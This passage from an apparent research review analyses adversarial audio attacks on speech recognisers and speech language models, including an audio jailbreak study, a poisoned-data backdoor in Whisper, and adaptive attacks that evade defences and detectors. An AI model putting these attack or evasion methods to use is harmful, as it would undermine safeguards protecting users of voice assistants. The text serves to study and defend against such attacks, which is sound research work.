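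| Fun-Audio-Chat | 214 | 211 | 920 | 84 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 187 | 179 | 913 | 83 |

The perturbations were very small, at most 0.0001 per sample. Żelasko and colleagues' one-step and seven-step attacks hardly changed Espresso's transcripts at that limit. The models and searches differ too much for a direct comparison, but delaying the end of a reply may well require less change to the sound than replacing its words.

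Most of the extra output was silence between fragments of speech, and the words of the reply stayed nearly the same. ChatGPT compared the text of the attacked replies with the replies to clean audio and rated the match at 4.75 out of 5 on average. When Cheng and colleagues removed the part of the search that protects the encoder's output, the score fell to 3.92, while the average length changed only from 950 to 938 tokens. (The 950 appears to describe the same attack on Fun-Audio-Chat as the 920 in the table, and the study doesn't explain the difference.)

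This score overstates the quality for a user, because ChatGPT was given only the text, without the long silences. In a live conversation, a correct answer interrupted by silence may be almost as frustrating as a wrong one. The burden on the operator is also uncertain. Peak memory rose by 21 per cent for LFM2.5-Audio and 8 per cent for Fun-Audio-Chat, much less than the replies lengthened. Generating four or five times as many tokens should keep the hardware busy for much longer, but Cheng and colleagues did not report response times. The attack also transferred poorly, since perturbations developed on one model succeeded on another only 7 to 13 per cent of the time.

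## The same attack scored on transcription and on understanding

In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain and colleagues developed seven perturbations against a model that answers questions about videos, then added the same sounds to audiobook recordings and had Whisper transcribe them. The perturbations rank very differently by WER than by wrong answers, so success at corrupting transcripts was a poor predictor of success at corrupting understanding. Several features of the experiment make it hard to say why.

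### Seven perturbations, two rankings

The model, VideoLLAMA2, receives a video, its soundtrack and a written question. Separate encoders convert the pictures and the sound into vectors, and a 28-layer language model uses both to answer the question. Hussain and colleagues had full access to the model but changed only the soundtrack. Each perturbation is a universal ten-second sound, repeated for longer recordings.

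Each attack optimises its perturbation for a different objective. The language-model-loss attack lowers the probability of the correct answer. The encoder attack makes the audio encoder's vectors for the altered sound as different as possible from those for the original, without using the correct answers. Three attacks target attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes at each layer. One reduces the weight on the video, one increases the weight on the audio, and one pushes the weights towards a random pattern. The hidden-state attack changes the vectors inside the language model. The combined attack minimises the sum of all six objectives.

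The table shows results on AVQA, the multiple-choice questions about everyday sounds, and for Whisper large-v2 on LibriSpeech. VideoLLAMA2 answered 95.6 per cent of the AVQA questions correctly before the attacks. The last column gives the scale-invariant SNR, which is lower when the perturbation is louder.

| Attack | AVQA: correct answers turned wrong (%) | AVQA: accuracy under attack (%) | Whisper: success rate (%) | Whisper: rise in WER (points) | SNR (dB) |
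|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 96.0 | 3.9 | 66.9 | 49.1 | −6.2 |
| Encoder | 89.1 | 11.0 | 97.4 | 95.9 | −1.8 |
| Audio attention | 56.2 | 41.0 | 9.3 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| Video attention | 18.7 | 92.0 | 18.0 | 10.0 | −1.0 |
| Random attention | 17.2 | 91.0 | 11.3 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Hidden states | 15.1 | 79.5 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Language-model loss | 10.3 | 85.0 | 98.2 | 97.2 | −11.5 |

The language-model-loss attack has the lowest success rate on AVQA and the highest on Whisper. The audio-attention attack is third on AVQA but sixth on Whisper, while the encoder attack is second on both. The Spearman rank correlation between the two success rates is only 0.11, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. Without the language-model-loss attack, the correlation rises to 0.77, so most of the disagreement comes from that one attack.

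That perturbation's last place depends on the length of the search and the data used. The version in the table came from 300,000 updates on 2,000 questions. Another version, from 500,000 updates on 10,000 questions, changed 93.2 per cent of correct answers to wrong ones, which would put it second. Hussain and colleagues conclude that a longer search matters more than additional data, but their results are erratic. With 200,000 updates, the success rate was 64.1 per cent for 1,000 questions, 78.8 per cent for 10,000 and 1.9 per cent for 20,000. They give no Whisper results for these other versions.

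The hidden-state attack also did better when it targeted only the first ten layers. Its success rate rose from 15.1 to 32.9 per cent, enough to move it from sixth place to fourth. The ranking therefore compares the seven particular sounds tested more than the general methods of attack behind them.

### How much of the damage is loudness?

Hussain and colleagues conclude that speech recognisers respond mainly to the amount of distortion and much less to the form of the attack. The results give this some support, because ranking the attacks by loudness produces almost the same order as ranking them by the rise in Whisper's WER, with only the encoder and combined attacks swapped. The language-model-loss sound had about 14 times as much energy as the original audio, so Whisper unsurprisingly could not transcribe the speech beneath it.

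The encoder attack does not fit this explanation. It was 4.5 decibels quieter than the combined attack but raised the WER by almost twice as much. It was less than one decibel louder than the video-attention attack, yet it raised the WER by 95.9 points, while the video-attention attack raised it by 10.0. The two attacks also had similar scores on LPIPS, the study's other measure of distortion, at 0.08 and 0.07. Hussain and colleagues attribute the encoder attack's effect to structured vulnerabilities instead of brute-force corruption in their appendix, which is hard to reconcile with their general conclusion.

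It is less clear why a sound developed on VideoLLAMA2's encoder works so well against Whisper, which has a different encoder. The perturbation may disrupt features that many audio models use. It reduced the similarity between clean and altered vectors to 0.62 on PANNs, a separate network for labelling sounds, and to 0.50 on VideoLLAMA2's own encoder. But any loud sound would reduce the similarity somewhat. All seven searches normally began from the same recording of bells, so testing the original recording at matched loudness would have been a useful control. Hussain and colleagues report neither this test nor one with random noise.

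A fixed sound also has a different SNR on each recording. The paper gives one average SNR per attack and doesn't specify whether it comes from the videos or the audiobooks. If the audiobooks were quieter than the videos, the perturbations were louder relative to the recordings in the Whisper test than these averages suggest.

The appendix gives only the rise in WER, not the clean or attacked rate. If Whisper's clean WER was a few per cent, the two strongest attacks raised it to about 100 per cent, which could mean that the transcripts were empty or that every word was replaced.

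Hussain and colleagues do not state how they defined a successful attack on Whisper, but their weakest attack gives a slight clue. It succeeded on 7.4 per cent of recordings and raised the average WER by 3.6 points. If WER did not change in the other recordings, it rose by an average of about 49 points in the successful ones. Either they required more than one wrong word to count an attack as successful, or the damage was concentrated in a few recordings.

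### Checking the AVQA figures

The combined attack reduced VideoLLAMA2's accuracy from 95.6 to 3.9 per cent, a loss of 91.7 points. The success rate of 96.0 per cent leaves out the questions that the model already got wrong. Accuracy A′ after an attack is

A′ = A(1 − f) + (1 − A)g

where A is the clean accuracy, f is the share of correct answers that became wrong, and g is the share of wrong answers that became right. Out of 100 questions, the model first answered 95.6 correctly. The attack made 91.8 of these wrong and left 3.8 right. The measured accuracy was 3.9 per cent, so almost none of the original errors became correct answers, and the two figures agree.

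The same check fails for two weaker attacks. The video-attention attack supposedly turned 18.7 per cent of correct answers wrong, which would lower accuracy by 17.9 points. Even if every original error had become a correct answer, accuracy could not have exceeded 82.1 per cent, but the reported accuracy is 92.0. For the random-attention attack, the maximum is 83.5 and the reported figure is 91.0. The two columns probably come from different runs or different questions, unless one contains an error. Ranked by loss of accuracy, the language-model-loss attack would be fifth instead of last, ahead of both these attacks.

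*AVQA* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives every question one correct answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing should be right 25 per cent of the time. On the 2,000 questions tested, a guesser would almost always score between 23 and 27 per cent. The model scored 3.9 per cent under attack, so the attack did more than remove the information the model needed to answer.

The combined attack may have had this effect because its search used the correct answers and tried to make them less likely. The encoder attack never used the answers, but it too reduced accuracy to 11.0 per cent. Perhaps the false sound consistently pointed the model towards wrong options. Yang and colleagues encouraged annotators to write wrong answers that would seem right to someone using only the picture or only the sound, so some questions contain such an option.

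Alternatively, the model may have stopped giving usable answers. Hussain and colleagues count any output that differs from the correct answer as a failure, with no separate rule for blank or malformed outputs, so describing the video instead of choosing an option would count the same as a wrong choice. The average confidence of the model's wrong outputs under the combined attack was 0.85, against 0.93 on clean audio. This suggests the model was not hesitating between options, but it does not show that the outputs were valid answers. *Do Modern Video-LLMs Need to Listen?* (2025) handles this problem more carefully in a test of GPT-4o, where the scoring software identifies refusals so that a stray letter in one can't count as a correct choice.

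### When the video supplies the answer

AVQA is also an odd test of whether a model understands sound. In *Do Modern Video-LLMs Need to Listen?*, GPT-4o answered about 76 per cent of the questions correctly in each of two runs from a single frame with no sound. Yang and colleagues found a similar result with a much smaller model, which scored 87.8 per cent with sound, video and question, and 81.6 per cent without the sound. It scored 48.0 per cent with only the question and its options.

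This may explain why the language-model-loss attack did so little damage on AVQA. If the perturbation only drowned out the soundtrack, VideoLLAMA2 could still answer from the picture. Its accuracy fell by 10.6 points, not much more than the 6.2 points the smaller model lost without sound, and its average attention to audio and video barely changed. Whisper receives only audio, so the same loud sound destroyed its transcripts.

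Results from another model, Qwen2.5-Omni, support this explanation. When Hussain and colleagues tried the same language-model-loss sound on it, only 4.6 per cent of correct answers became wrong. According to the appendix, Qwen2.5-Omni has a Whisper-style audio encoder, so the question-answering models probably did not simply have an encoder that could cope with the noise. However, Qwen2.5-Omni's encoder is not identical to the one in Whisper large-v2.

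The audio-attention attack probably exploits the opposite situation, in which the model relies too much on a misleading soundtrack. It raised the average attention score for audio from 9.0 to 21.5, and the combined attack raised it to 29.2. Such an attack can draw a model's attention away from a picture that shows the answer, which can't happen in a system that only transcribes speech. Attention can't be the whole explanation, since the encoder attack raised the score only to 13.6 and still turned 89.1 per cent of correct answers wrong.

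Hussain and colleagues do not report VideoLLAMA2's accuracy with the soundtrack switched off. That figure would show how much accuracy the model loses from having no sound, and any further loss under attack would come from the perturbation misleading it. *HumanVBench* (2024) found that on questions about people in videos, a version of the model that also receives audio did not do significantly better than one that receives only pictures, probably because it does not process speech well. A model that gains little from a soundtrack can therefore still be badly misled by it.

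### The other question sets

Results on the other two collections make it doubtful that the rankings differ because one measures transcription and the other understanding. On Music-AVQA, where the model gives short answers to questions about musical performances, the success rates ranged only from 7.9 to 13.8 per cent. The language-model-loss attack ranked third on Music-AVQA and also on AVSD, where the model describes people's everyday activities.

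The AVSD ranking is closer to Whisper's than to AVQA's. Its rank correlation with Whisper's is 0.86, and the last four attacks are in the same order. AVSD is also an understanding task, and the attacked model was again VideoLLAMA2, so AVQA is the exception. AVQA is also the collection on which Hussain and colleagues developed these perturbations. The AVSD evidence is weak, because a language model judged the descriptions and even ineffective attacks had high success rates. *VideoLLAMA 2* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, reports a clean score of only 57.2 per cent on AVSD. If the judge was about as strict, the success rates cover little more than half of the videos.

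The researchers also developed three attacks on Music-AVQA instead of AVQA. The encoder attack succeeded on 89.1 per cent of the music questions but 2.3 per cent of those in AVQA. The hidden-state attack succeeded on 55.3 per cent of the music questions, compared with 15.1 per cent when they developed and tested it on AVQA. Changing the development data can therefore make as much difference as changing the task.

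The Whisper test changed the task, the model and the recordings at once, and the attacker also lost access to the target model. *SOUNDBREAK* is good evidence that a sound's success in one setting may be a poor predictor of its success in another, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from scoring understanding instead of transcription.

### An attack on shared speech encoders

A 2021 experiment by Wu and colleagues controls some of these differences better because the same pretrained speech encoder processes the sound in every test. They attacked systems from SUPERB, a benchmark in which the encoder's parameters stay fixed and developers add a small model for each task, such as transcription or intent classification.

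For each recording, the attackers searched for the perturbation that most changed the encoder's output, whatever the task:

maximise ‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖₂ over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here z is the average of the vectors from all the encoder's layers. They tested two encoders, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, and compared the attack with random noise of about the same relative energy. For each task they chose 100 recordings at random and repeated the experiment three times. The table gives the average scores in per cent. For the three error rates, a higher score is worse.

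| Score | wav2vec 2.0, noise | wav2vec 2.0, attack | HuBERT, noise | HuBERT, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WER | 0.5 | 19.2 | 0.1 | 26.8 |
| Phoneme error rate | 1.1 | 28.3 | 0.4 | 18.7 |
| Keyword accuracy | 98.7 | 65.7 | 99.7 | 64.3 |
| Intent accuracy | 93.7 | 55.7 | 99.7 | 69.7 |
| F1 for slot types | 99.7 | 88.6 | 99.9 | 76.9 |
| Character error rate in slot values | 0.7 | 20.2 | 0.3 | 36.5 |
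| Speaker identification accuracy | 97.7 | 81.3 | 98.7 | 76.3 |
| Emotion accuracy | 95.7 | 79.3 | 99.0 | 78.3 |

Random noise did far less damage than the attack on every task. In a listening test, five people heard pairs of clean and attacked recordings and tried to pick the one that matched a reference. They were right 58.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the perturbations were hard to hear but perhaps not inaudible.

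The two encoders rank differently on WER and intent accuracy. Under attack, HuBERT had the higher WER, by 7.6 points, but wav2vec 2.0 lost more intents, by 14.0 points. These differences are about six and three times their standard errors, respectively, so chance is not a very likely explanation for either, although there were only three repetitions.

Slot filling is also a form of understanding, but HuBERT did worse on it, as it did on transcription measured by WER. The small task models may explain this. Both tasks use the same recurrent network trained with CTC, while phoneme and intent recognition, on which wav2vec 2.0 did worse, use a single linear layer. Keyword, speaker and emotion recognition also use a linear layer, but the differences between the encoders on those tasks were too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. The form of the task model may therefore matter as much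 as whether it outputs words or meaning.

WER and intent accuracy no longer disagreed when Wu and colleagues developed the perturbation on one encoder and tested it on the other. Perturbations developed on HuBERT gave wav2vec 2.0 a WER of 5.5 per cent and an intent accuracy of 88.3 per cent. Those developed on wav2vec 2.0 gave HuBERT a WER of 1.9 per cent and an intent accuracy of 98.3 per cent, so wav2vec 2.0 was more vulnerable by both measures.

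Like *SOUNDBREAK*, this experiment has the problem that its transcripts and intents came from different datasets, LibriSpeech and Fluent Speech Commands. The scores on clean audio are also surprisingly good, with a WER of zero and 100 per cent intent accuracy. Perhaps the researchers kept only recordings that the systems handled correctly, or used the output for clean audio as the reference, but they do not explain this.

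Later work has studied attacks on transcription and on understanding separately. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) examines targeted attacks that transfer between recognisers built on encoders of this type. It traces the vulnerability mainly to self-supervised pretraining, in which an encoder learns from speech without transcripts.

Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, tested the recognition of keywords, intents, speakers and emotions. They attacked large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, and a third encoder, WavLM, at an SNR of 30 decibels. Their attacks had full access to the task model, unlike those of Wu and colleagues. A recording counted as correct only if the system withstood all four attacks. The intent accuracy of undefended systems fell from 94.1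 to 2.7 per cent for wav2vec 2.0, from 97.0 to 4.6 for HuBERT and from 96.7 to 3.1 for WavLM. Emotion accuracy fell to about 1 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four emotions. This is possible because an attacker who knows the correct label can steer the system away from it.

The much larger losses suggest that the 2021 attack was far from the strongest possible, so a stronger one might change the 2021 ranking of tasks. Mousavi and colleagues report clean scores and the variation over three training runs, and use the same SNR for every task. But they don't include transcription, so their results don't show how an attack on the words compares with one on the intent.

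### What a fair comparison needs

Fluent Speech Commands would be a good place to start, because every recording is labeled with both its words and its intent. Researchers could attach two task models to one encoder, one for the transcript and one for the intent, or give a speech language model two different instructions. They could develop one perturbation against the transcript, another against the intent and a third against the encoder alone, and test all three on both tasks. If they tested only the transcript attack, a poor result on intents might just mean that the attack was designed to change the transcript.

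Researchers should test all the perturbations on the same recordings at the same SNR, and repeat the test at several SNRs. If they test only one, a strong attack may push the transcription and understanding scores close to their worst values and hide any difference. They also need random noise at each SNR as a control, and silence as another control for models that also use video.

Even then, WER and intent accuracy are not on the same scale, because one wrong word can spoil a whole command. If a command has three decisive words and the recogniser gets each word wrong independently with probability w, the chance of spoiling it is

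P = 1 − (1 − w)³

At a WER of 20 per cent from substitutions alone, this gives 49 per cent. So a fall in intent accuracy larger than the rise in WER is not evidence that understanding is more fragile.

Transcription and understanding scores can rank two attacks in opposite orders, as this example with invented numbers shows. Two attacks with the same SNR are each tested on 100 recordings of "turn the kitchen lights off". Attack A changes "turn" to "turned" and "the" to "a" in every recording, and "off" to "on" in 10. Attack B changes only "off" to "on", in 60 recordings. The text model ignores the first two words and interprets the rest correctly. Attack A therefore causes more word errors (210 against 60), but attack B causes more misunderstood commands (60 against 10).

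| Invented results | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| WER | 42% | 12% |
| Commands misunderstood | 10% | 60% |
| Expected if errors fell evenly on all words | 80% | 32% |

A would rank as the stronger attack in a study that scored only WER, and B in one that scored only intents, though both studies would have measured correctly. The last row, which uses the formula above, is more informative than either ranking because it shows that A damages meaning much less than its WER would suggest, and B much more. Real errors do not fall evenly, so researchers should replace this row with a measurement. They could add ordinary noise until the WER matches that of the attack, then compare the two intent accuracies.

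The choice of criterion could also reverse the ranking without any change in the transcripts. If success means getting at least one word wrong, A succeeds every time and B succeeds 60 per cent of the time. If success means that the lights stay on, A succeeds 10 per cent of the time and B 60 per cent. A study therefore needs to state its criterion for each task and use a reference that suits the task. In the attack by Ma and colleagues that turned translations into transcripts, WER against the original English fell as the translation failed. Blank and malformed outputs should be counted separately, because a system that gives no answer may be much less dangerous than one that carries out the wrong command.

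Clean scores and chance levels show how much of a model's performance an attack removed. The language-model-loss attack in *SOUNDBREAK* lowered VideoLLAMA2's score by 10.6 points, out of the 70.6 between its clean score and random guessing. The combined attack lowered it by 91.7 points, or 130 per cent of that range. A loss above 100 per cent puts the model below chance, a sign that the attack misled it or stopped it from giving valid answers.

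The combined attack's success rate is based on about 1,900 questions, so its sampling error is only about one percentage point either way. But in *SOUNDBREAK* the length of the search and the number of training questions changed success rates far more than that. A fair comparison would repeat each search from several starting points and report the spread. It should also compare the scores recording by recording, to show whether the commands with damaged transcripts are the ones the system misunderstood.

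## Defences and what they protect

A defence can clean the audio, change the recogniser, reject a suspicious transcript, help the text model tolerate errors, or check a request before the assistant carries it out. Most of the studies below measure WER or the share of attacks detected, and few test whether the system still understands the speaker. The results depend on what the attacker knows. An attack is adaptive if its designer knows about the defence and searches for a perturbation that defeats it. A defence tested only against non-adaptive attacks may fail against an adaptive one.

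### Cleaning the audio

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to a recording before the recogniser processes it, to try to mask the precise shape of the perturbation. Vocoder resynthesis replaces the waveform. It reduces the recording to its energy in each frequency band over time, then uses a neural network called a vocoder to generate new speech from that summary. This removes any part of the perturbation that the summary omits.

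In 2021, Żelasko and colleagues tested both defences against their strongest targeted attack. In the table, "noise" means the recogniser was also trained on noisy recordings. All figures are percentages.

| Recogniser and defence | Clean WER | Ground-truth WER | Target WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2, none | 10.9 | 102.4 | 5.1 |
| DeepSpeech 2, noise | 14.7 | 97.0 | 86.7 |
| DeepSpeech 2, noise training and vocoder | 17.0 | 37.2 | 102.4 |
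| The same, adaptive attack | 17.5 | 97.6 | 93.0 |
| Espresso, none | 4.4 | 102.6 | 4.0 |
| Espresso, noise | 5.6 | 98.7 | 26.4 |
| Espresso, noise training and vocoder | 5.2 | 15.8 | 101.7 |

Adding noise removed most of the attacker's control over DeepSpeech 2 but much less over Espresso, and neither recogniser recovered the speaker's words. When Espresso had not been trained on noisy data, the same noise raised its WER on clean speech to 11.9 per cent. The vocoder, by contrast, stopped the attacker's phrases from appearing and restored most of the original words, while raising Espresso's WER on clean speech by less than one point.

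Most of the recovery disappeared when the attacker's search accounted for the vocoder. DeepSpeech 2's ground-truth WER rose back to 97.6 per cent, although the attacker still could not make it output the chosen phrase. The researchers did not run this test on Espresso, which had the better results, because it would have needed too much computation.

More recent work replaces the vocoder with a neural audio codec, which compresses speech into entries from learned lists and then rebuilds it. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, put several codecs in front of the base version of Whisper. A many-step attack that could change each sample by at most 0.001 raised Whisper's WER from 5.3 to 38.5 per cent. The best codec reduced it to 8.9 per cent, and MP3 compression reduced it to 19.6. The same attack raised the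 WER of wav2vec 2.0 only from 3.9 to 10.1 per cent, but MP3 compression increased it further, to 17.5.

An adaptive attack on a codec is difficult because the codec picks the nearest entry in its list, which blocks the gradient just as a recogniser's choice of a single transcript does. Prescott and colleagues tried two ways round this. The first calculates the gradient as if the codec passed the sound through unaltered. With a limit of 0.005, this attack left Whisper with a WER of only about 7 per cent, compared with 76.8 per cent for an ordinary attack on Whisper without a codec. However, the researchers checked the attack's progress and found that its search had barely advanced, so the low WER is weak evidence that the defence works.

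Their second method replaces the nearest entry with a weighted average of all the entries e_j, with weights

w_j ∝ exp(−‖r − e_j‖² / τ)

where r is the vector that the codec needs to represent. This has a usable gradient, and lowering τ during the search brings the average closer to the codec's real choice. The resulting attack did substantially more damage and largely removed the advantage of the moderate compression settings that had seemed best. The low WER under the first attack was therefore partly a sign of a poor search. Prescott and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks on audiobook recordings, and scored only WER.

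The same caution applies to speech language models. Sadasivan and colleagues found that EnCodec, one of these codecs, stopped their "Hey Qwen" sound almost every time. A noise-reduction program at full strength always stopped the sound when it had been played through a loudspeaker and recorded on a phone, but the original file still worked 70 per cent of the time. These results are encouraging against an existing sound, but a search that models EnCodec, like the second one above, might find another sound that EnCodec doesn't stop.

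Other simple filters have had mixed results. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Shen, 2025) suggests that removing high frequencies could protect Whisper from attacks that suppress its output. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) tested MP3 and AAC compression and a third audio defence against sounds that make speech language models comply with harmful requests. All three weakened the attack, but it still succeeded more than 20 per cent of the time.

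AudioPure, a defence described in the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), restores the signal with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise step by step. But an attacker does not have to add noise. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes an attack that alters the features from which a vocoder builds speech, and reports that the attack remained effective on Whisper-large despite AudioPure. If the altered recording sounds like natural speech, a purifier may leave it unchanged.

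### Changing the recogniser

Adversarial training prepares a recogniser for attacks by including them in its training data. Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning*, combined this with a denoiser, a network that tries to turn attacked audio back into clean audio. For a denoiser g and a recogniser with loss L, the training solves

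minimise E[ max L(g(x + δ), y) ] over the networks' parameters, with the maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where E is the average over training recordings x and their transcripts y. The inner search looks for the most harmful perturbation, and the outer one adjusts the networks to withstand it. In one version, the researchers adjusted both networks. In another they left the recogniser alone and adjusted only the denoiser.

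They then ran adaptive targeted attacks of 500 steps. The table gives the results in per cent for a limit of 0.01 on each sample. All the defended systems also add a little random noise.

| Defence | Clean WER | Ground-truth WER | Target WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.53 | 97.81 | 40.71 |
| Noise only | 4.78 | 101.41 | 16.37 |
| Denoiser trained separately | 4.63 | 94.05 | 55.40 |
| Recogniser adjusted, no denoiser | 4.97 | 68.84 | 91.07 |
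| Both adjusted together | 5.17 | 62.36 | 97.94 |
| Only the denoiser adjusted | 5.70 | 25.40 | 100.05 |

The separately trained denoiser helped little, because it had been trained on precomputed attacks and the attacker could now take it into account when searching for new ones. Fine-tuning the denoiser on newly generated attacks worked much better. Adding noise alone seems to have brought the transcript closer to the attacker's chosen phrase.

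Joshi and colleagues report that the best defence lowered ground-truth WER by an average of 45.08 points. This average combines a fall of 72 points at a perturbation limit of 0.01 with one of 18 points at 0.1, where the WER was still 82.8 per cent. The researchers point out that perturbations at the higher limit are very easy to hear. Against a one-step attack at 0.1, the WER was higher with the defence (90.1 per cent) than without it (74.8 per cent).

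The best defence raised WER on clean speech by 1.17 percentage points, from 4.53 to 5.70 per cent. The researchers call this slight, but users face the higher error rate on every command, and most of them may never meet an attacker. If a command has three decisive words and errors are independent, the increase raises the share of spoiled commands from about 13 to about 16 per cent. Under attack, the defended system's WER of 25.4 per cent would spoil about 58 per cent of commands, which would still make an assistant very unreliable. These estimates are rough, since the study did not measure understanding.

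*Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that needs no training. For each recording, it randomly picks one of three formats for storing the recogniser's numbers, and each format rounds them differently. Ordinary speech gives almost the same transcript in every format, but an adversarial perturbation may depend on tiny differences that rounding changes.

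The defence changed Whisper's clean WER by at most 0.02 points. The increase was larger on one sequence-to-sequence recogniser, whose WER rose from 2.92 to 3.84 per cent. The protection was modest. Across three versions of Whisper and two targeted attacks, the attacker's exact sentence still appeared in 49 to 77 per cent of trials, compared with 92 to 100 per cent in the format the attacker had prepared for. A random choice among three formats picks that one a third of the time. Pizarro and colleagues compared the outputs only with the attacker's text, so their results show how often the attacker's sentence failed to appear, but not whether the recogniser transcribed the speaker's own words instead.

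### A lower error rate and the same wrong request

Suppose an attack makes the recogniser write "turned a kitchen light on" when someone says "turn the kitchen lights off". Four of the five words are wrong, so the WER is 80 per cent. A defence that cleans the audio changes the transcript to "turn the kitchen lights on", which lowers the WER to 20 per cent. Most studies would count this as a large success, but the lights still come on. A different defence might produce "turned a kitchen light off", which has a WER of 60 per cent, but the assistant would probably do what the speaker wanted.

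A cleaner transcript can be more dangerous than a garbled one. An assistant that receives a badly garbled command may ask the speaker to repeat it. If a defence repairs everything except the decisive word, the command is still wrong but reads fluently, so nothing prompts the assistant to ask.

*GhostWord* (2026) provides evidence of a similar problem with a backdoor planted in Whisper-small through poisoned training data. This backdoor acts on individual words, while an older one, BadNet, ruins the whole transcript. The table gives percentages for both on recordings that contain the trigger. The success rate is the study's own measure of whether the backdoor worked.

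| Backdoor and defence | WER with trigger | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet, no defence | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| BadNet, voice-activity detection | 16.7 | 2.5 |
| GhostWord, no defence | 26.0 | 90.8 |
| GhostWord, voice-activity detection | 25.7 | 89.1 |
| GhostWord, further training on clean data | 26.8 | 86.0 |

Voice-activity detection, which picks out the stretches that contain speech, stopped BadNet but had almost no effect on the word-level backdoor. The system with the word-level backdoor had a clean WER of about 15 per cent, so someone looking only at WER might think it was in fairly good condition. Two other defences reduced the word-level backdoor's success rate to 13.1 and 2.1 per cent, but they raised clean WER to 71.2 and 59.2 per cent, which left the recogniser of little use.

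### Detecting an attack from the output

A detector leaves the transcript as it is and decides whether to trust it. Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023), in *DistriBlock*, look at the probabilities that the recogniser gives to each possible next piece of text. On clear speech it usually puts nearly all the probability on one piece. Under attack it may spread the probability more widely, which raises the entropy

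H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

where p_i is the probability of the i-th piece. DistriBlock averages this and similar quantities over a recording, and its simplest version flags any recording whose score would be unusual for clean speech. It needs no examples of attacks, but it does need access to the probabilities.

Researchers often score detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked recording is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The DistriBlock detector averaged 0.99 across seven recognisers in four languages when separating targeted attacks from clean speech, and 0.97 when separating them from speech with background noise. It did less well on untargeted attacks, averaging about 0.87 for projected gradient descent and 0.60 for a black-box attack that caused relatively few word errors.

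A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 recordings, 100 of them attacked, and its detector catches 95 per cent of attacks and flags 1 per cent of clean recordings. The detector raises 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in ten is real. This may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the assistant ask the speaker to repeat the command. For untargeted attacks, Pizarro and colleagues aimed for a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent while catching at least half the attacks. The simplest detector flagged 49 per cent of clean recordings on average, and a neural-network version flagged 15 per cent.

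Another kind of detector runs the recogniser several times with small random changes and checks whether the transcripts agree. *Detecting Audio Attacks on ASR Systems with Dropout Uncertainty* (Jayashankar, Le Roux and Moulin, 2020) uses dropout, which switches off some of the network's units at random. The method transcribes each recording 50 times with a tenth of the units off, then measures how far the transcripts differ from the most typical one. The detector classified 96.5 per cent of recordings correctly against the ordinary Carlini and Wagner attack, and 88.5 per cent against an attack designed to survive dropout.

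That adaptive test could have been harder. The researchers trained the attack with 5% of the units dropped, half the detector's rate, because at higher rates the search rarely produced the target phrase. They also searched for one sound that would survive both dropout and noise reduction, but the search did not finish in a reasonable time. This is some evidence that the combination is hard to beat, although a better search might succeed.

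DistriBlock also presents an attack that makes the recogniser's probabilities look normal. Against this attack, the simplest detector classified only 45.4 per cent of recordings correctly, slightly worse than guessing. But the new perturbations were much louder, so DistriBlock adds a second check that compares the transcripts before and after filtering the recording. This raised accuracy to 92.4 per cent. The attack was designed to evade only the first detector, so the experiment doesn't show how well the two checks would work against an attacker who knew about both.

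The 2026 study of numerical precision also used disagreement between formats as a detector, which took only 0.08 seconds per recording and had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.86 for Whisper. In tests on German speech with CTC recognisers, adaptive attacks reduced this type of detector to guessing. Pizarro and colleagues then combined it with entropy in two ways and attacked both combinations. Every attack still produced the attacker's exact text, and one combination again did no better than guessing. But getting past it required a far louder perturbation, with an SNR between −0.5 and 3.6 decibels instead of about 18. A person in the room would notice this, but the attack could still go unnoticed in an empty room or an automatic transcription service.

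Chen and colleagues tested a detector for speech language models that examines how the model distributes its attention. When the attacker knew about the detector, its precision fell to 0.90 and its recall to 0.69, so it missed nearly a third of the attacks. Most detectors do worse in adaptive tests, but an attacker who can try several sounds would soon find one that passes.

### Making the text model tolerate errors

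Researchers test defences in the text-understanding model on intents instead of words, which makes the results better evidence of whether the defences protect understanding. However, the errors in these tests almost always come from ordinary speech recognition rather than adversarial attacks.

Avila and colleagues tried two such defences on transcripts from CMU Sphinx, the weakest of their three recognisers. In the first, they changed words at random in 30 per cent of the training sentences. In the second, they trained a separate model on the audio and averaged its probabilities with those of the text model. The table gives F1 scores in per cent.

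| Test | Text only | Text, trained on errors | Text and audio | Text and audio, trained on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent Speech Commands | 50.1 | 59.2 | 93.3 | 95.1 |
| SNIPS | 56.2 | 59.0 | 72.0 | 75.9 |
| SLURP, scenarios | 40.3 | 40.3 | 66.6 | 68.5 |
| SLURP, actions | 37.3 | 37.5 | 58.3 | 60.0 |
| SLURP, intents | 30.9 | 31.7 | 52.0 | 54.2 |

Random word changes helped with the two simpler collections and made almost no difference on SLURP. Real recognition errors are not random, which may be why training on a recogniser's actual output helped BERT much more in ASR-GLUE. Adding audio produced larger gains, but they came mostly from the audio model, which by itself was only two points worse on SLURP's intents than the combined system. When the transcripts were correct, the combined system scored lower than text alone, with 94.1 per cent against 98.3 on SNIPS and 83.9 against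 86.4 on SLURP's intents.

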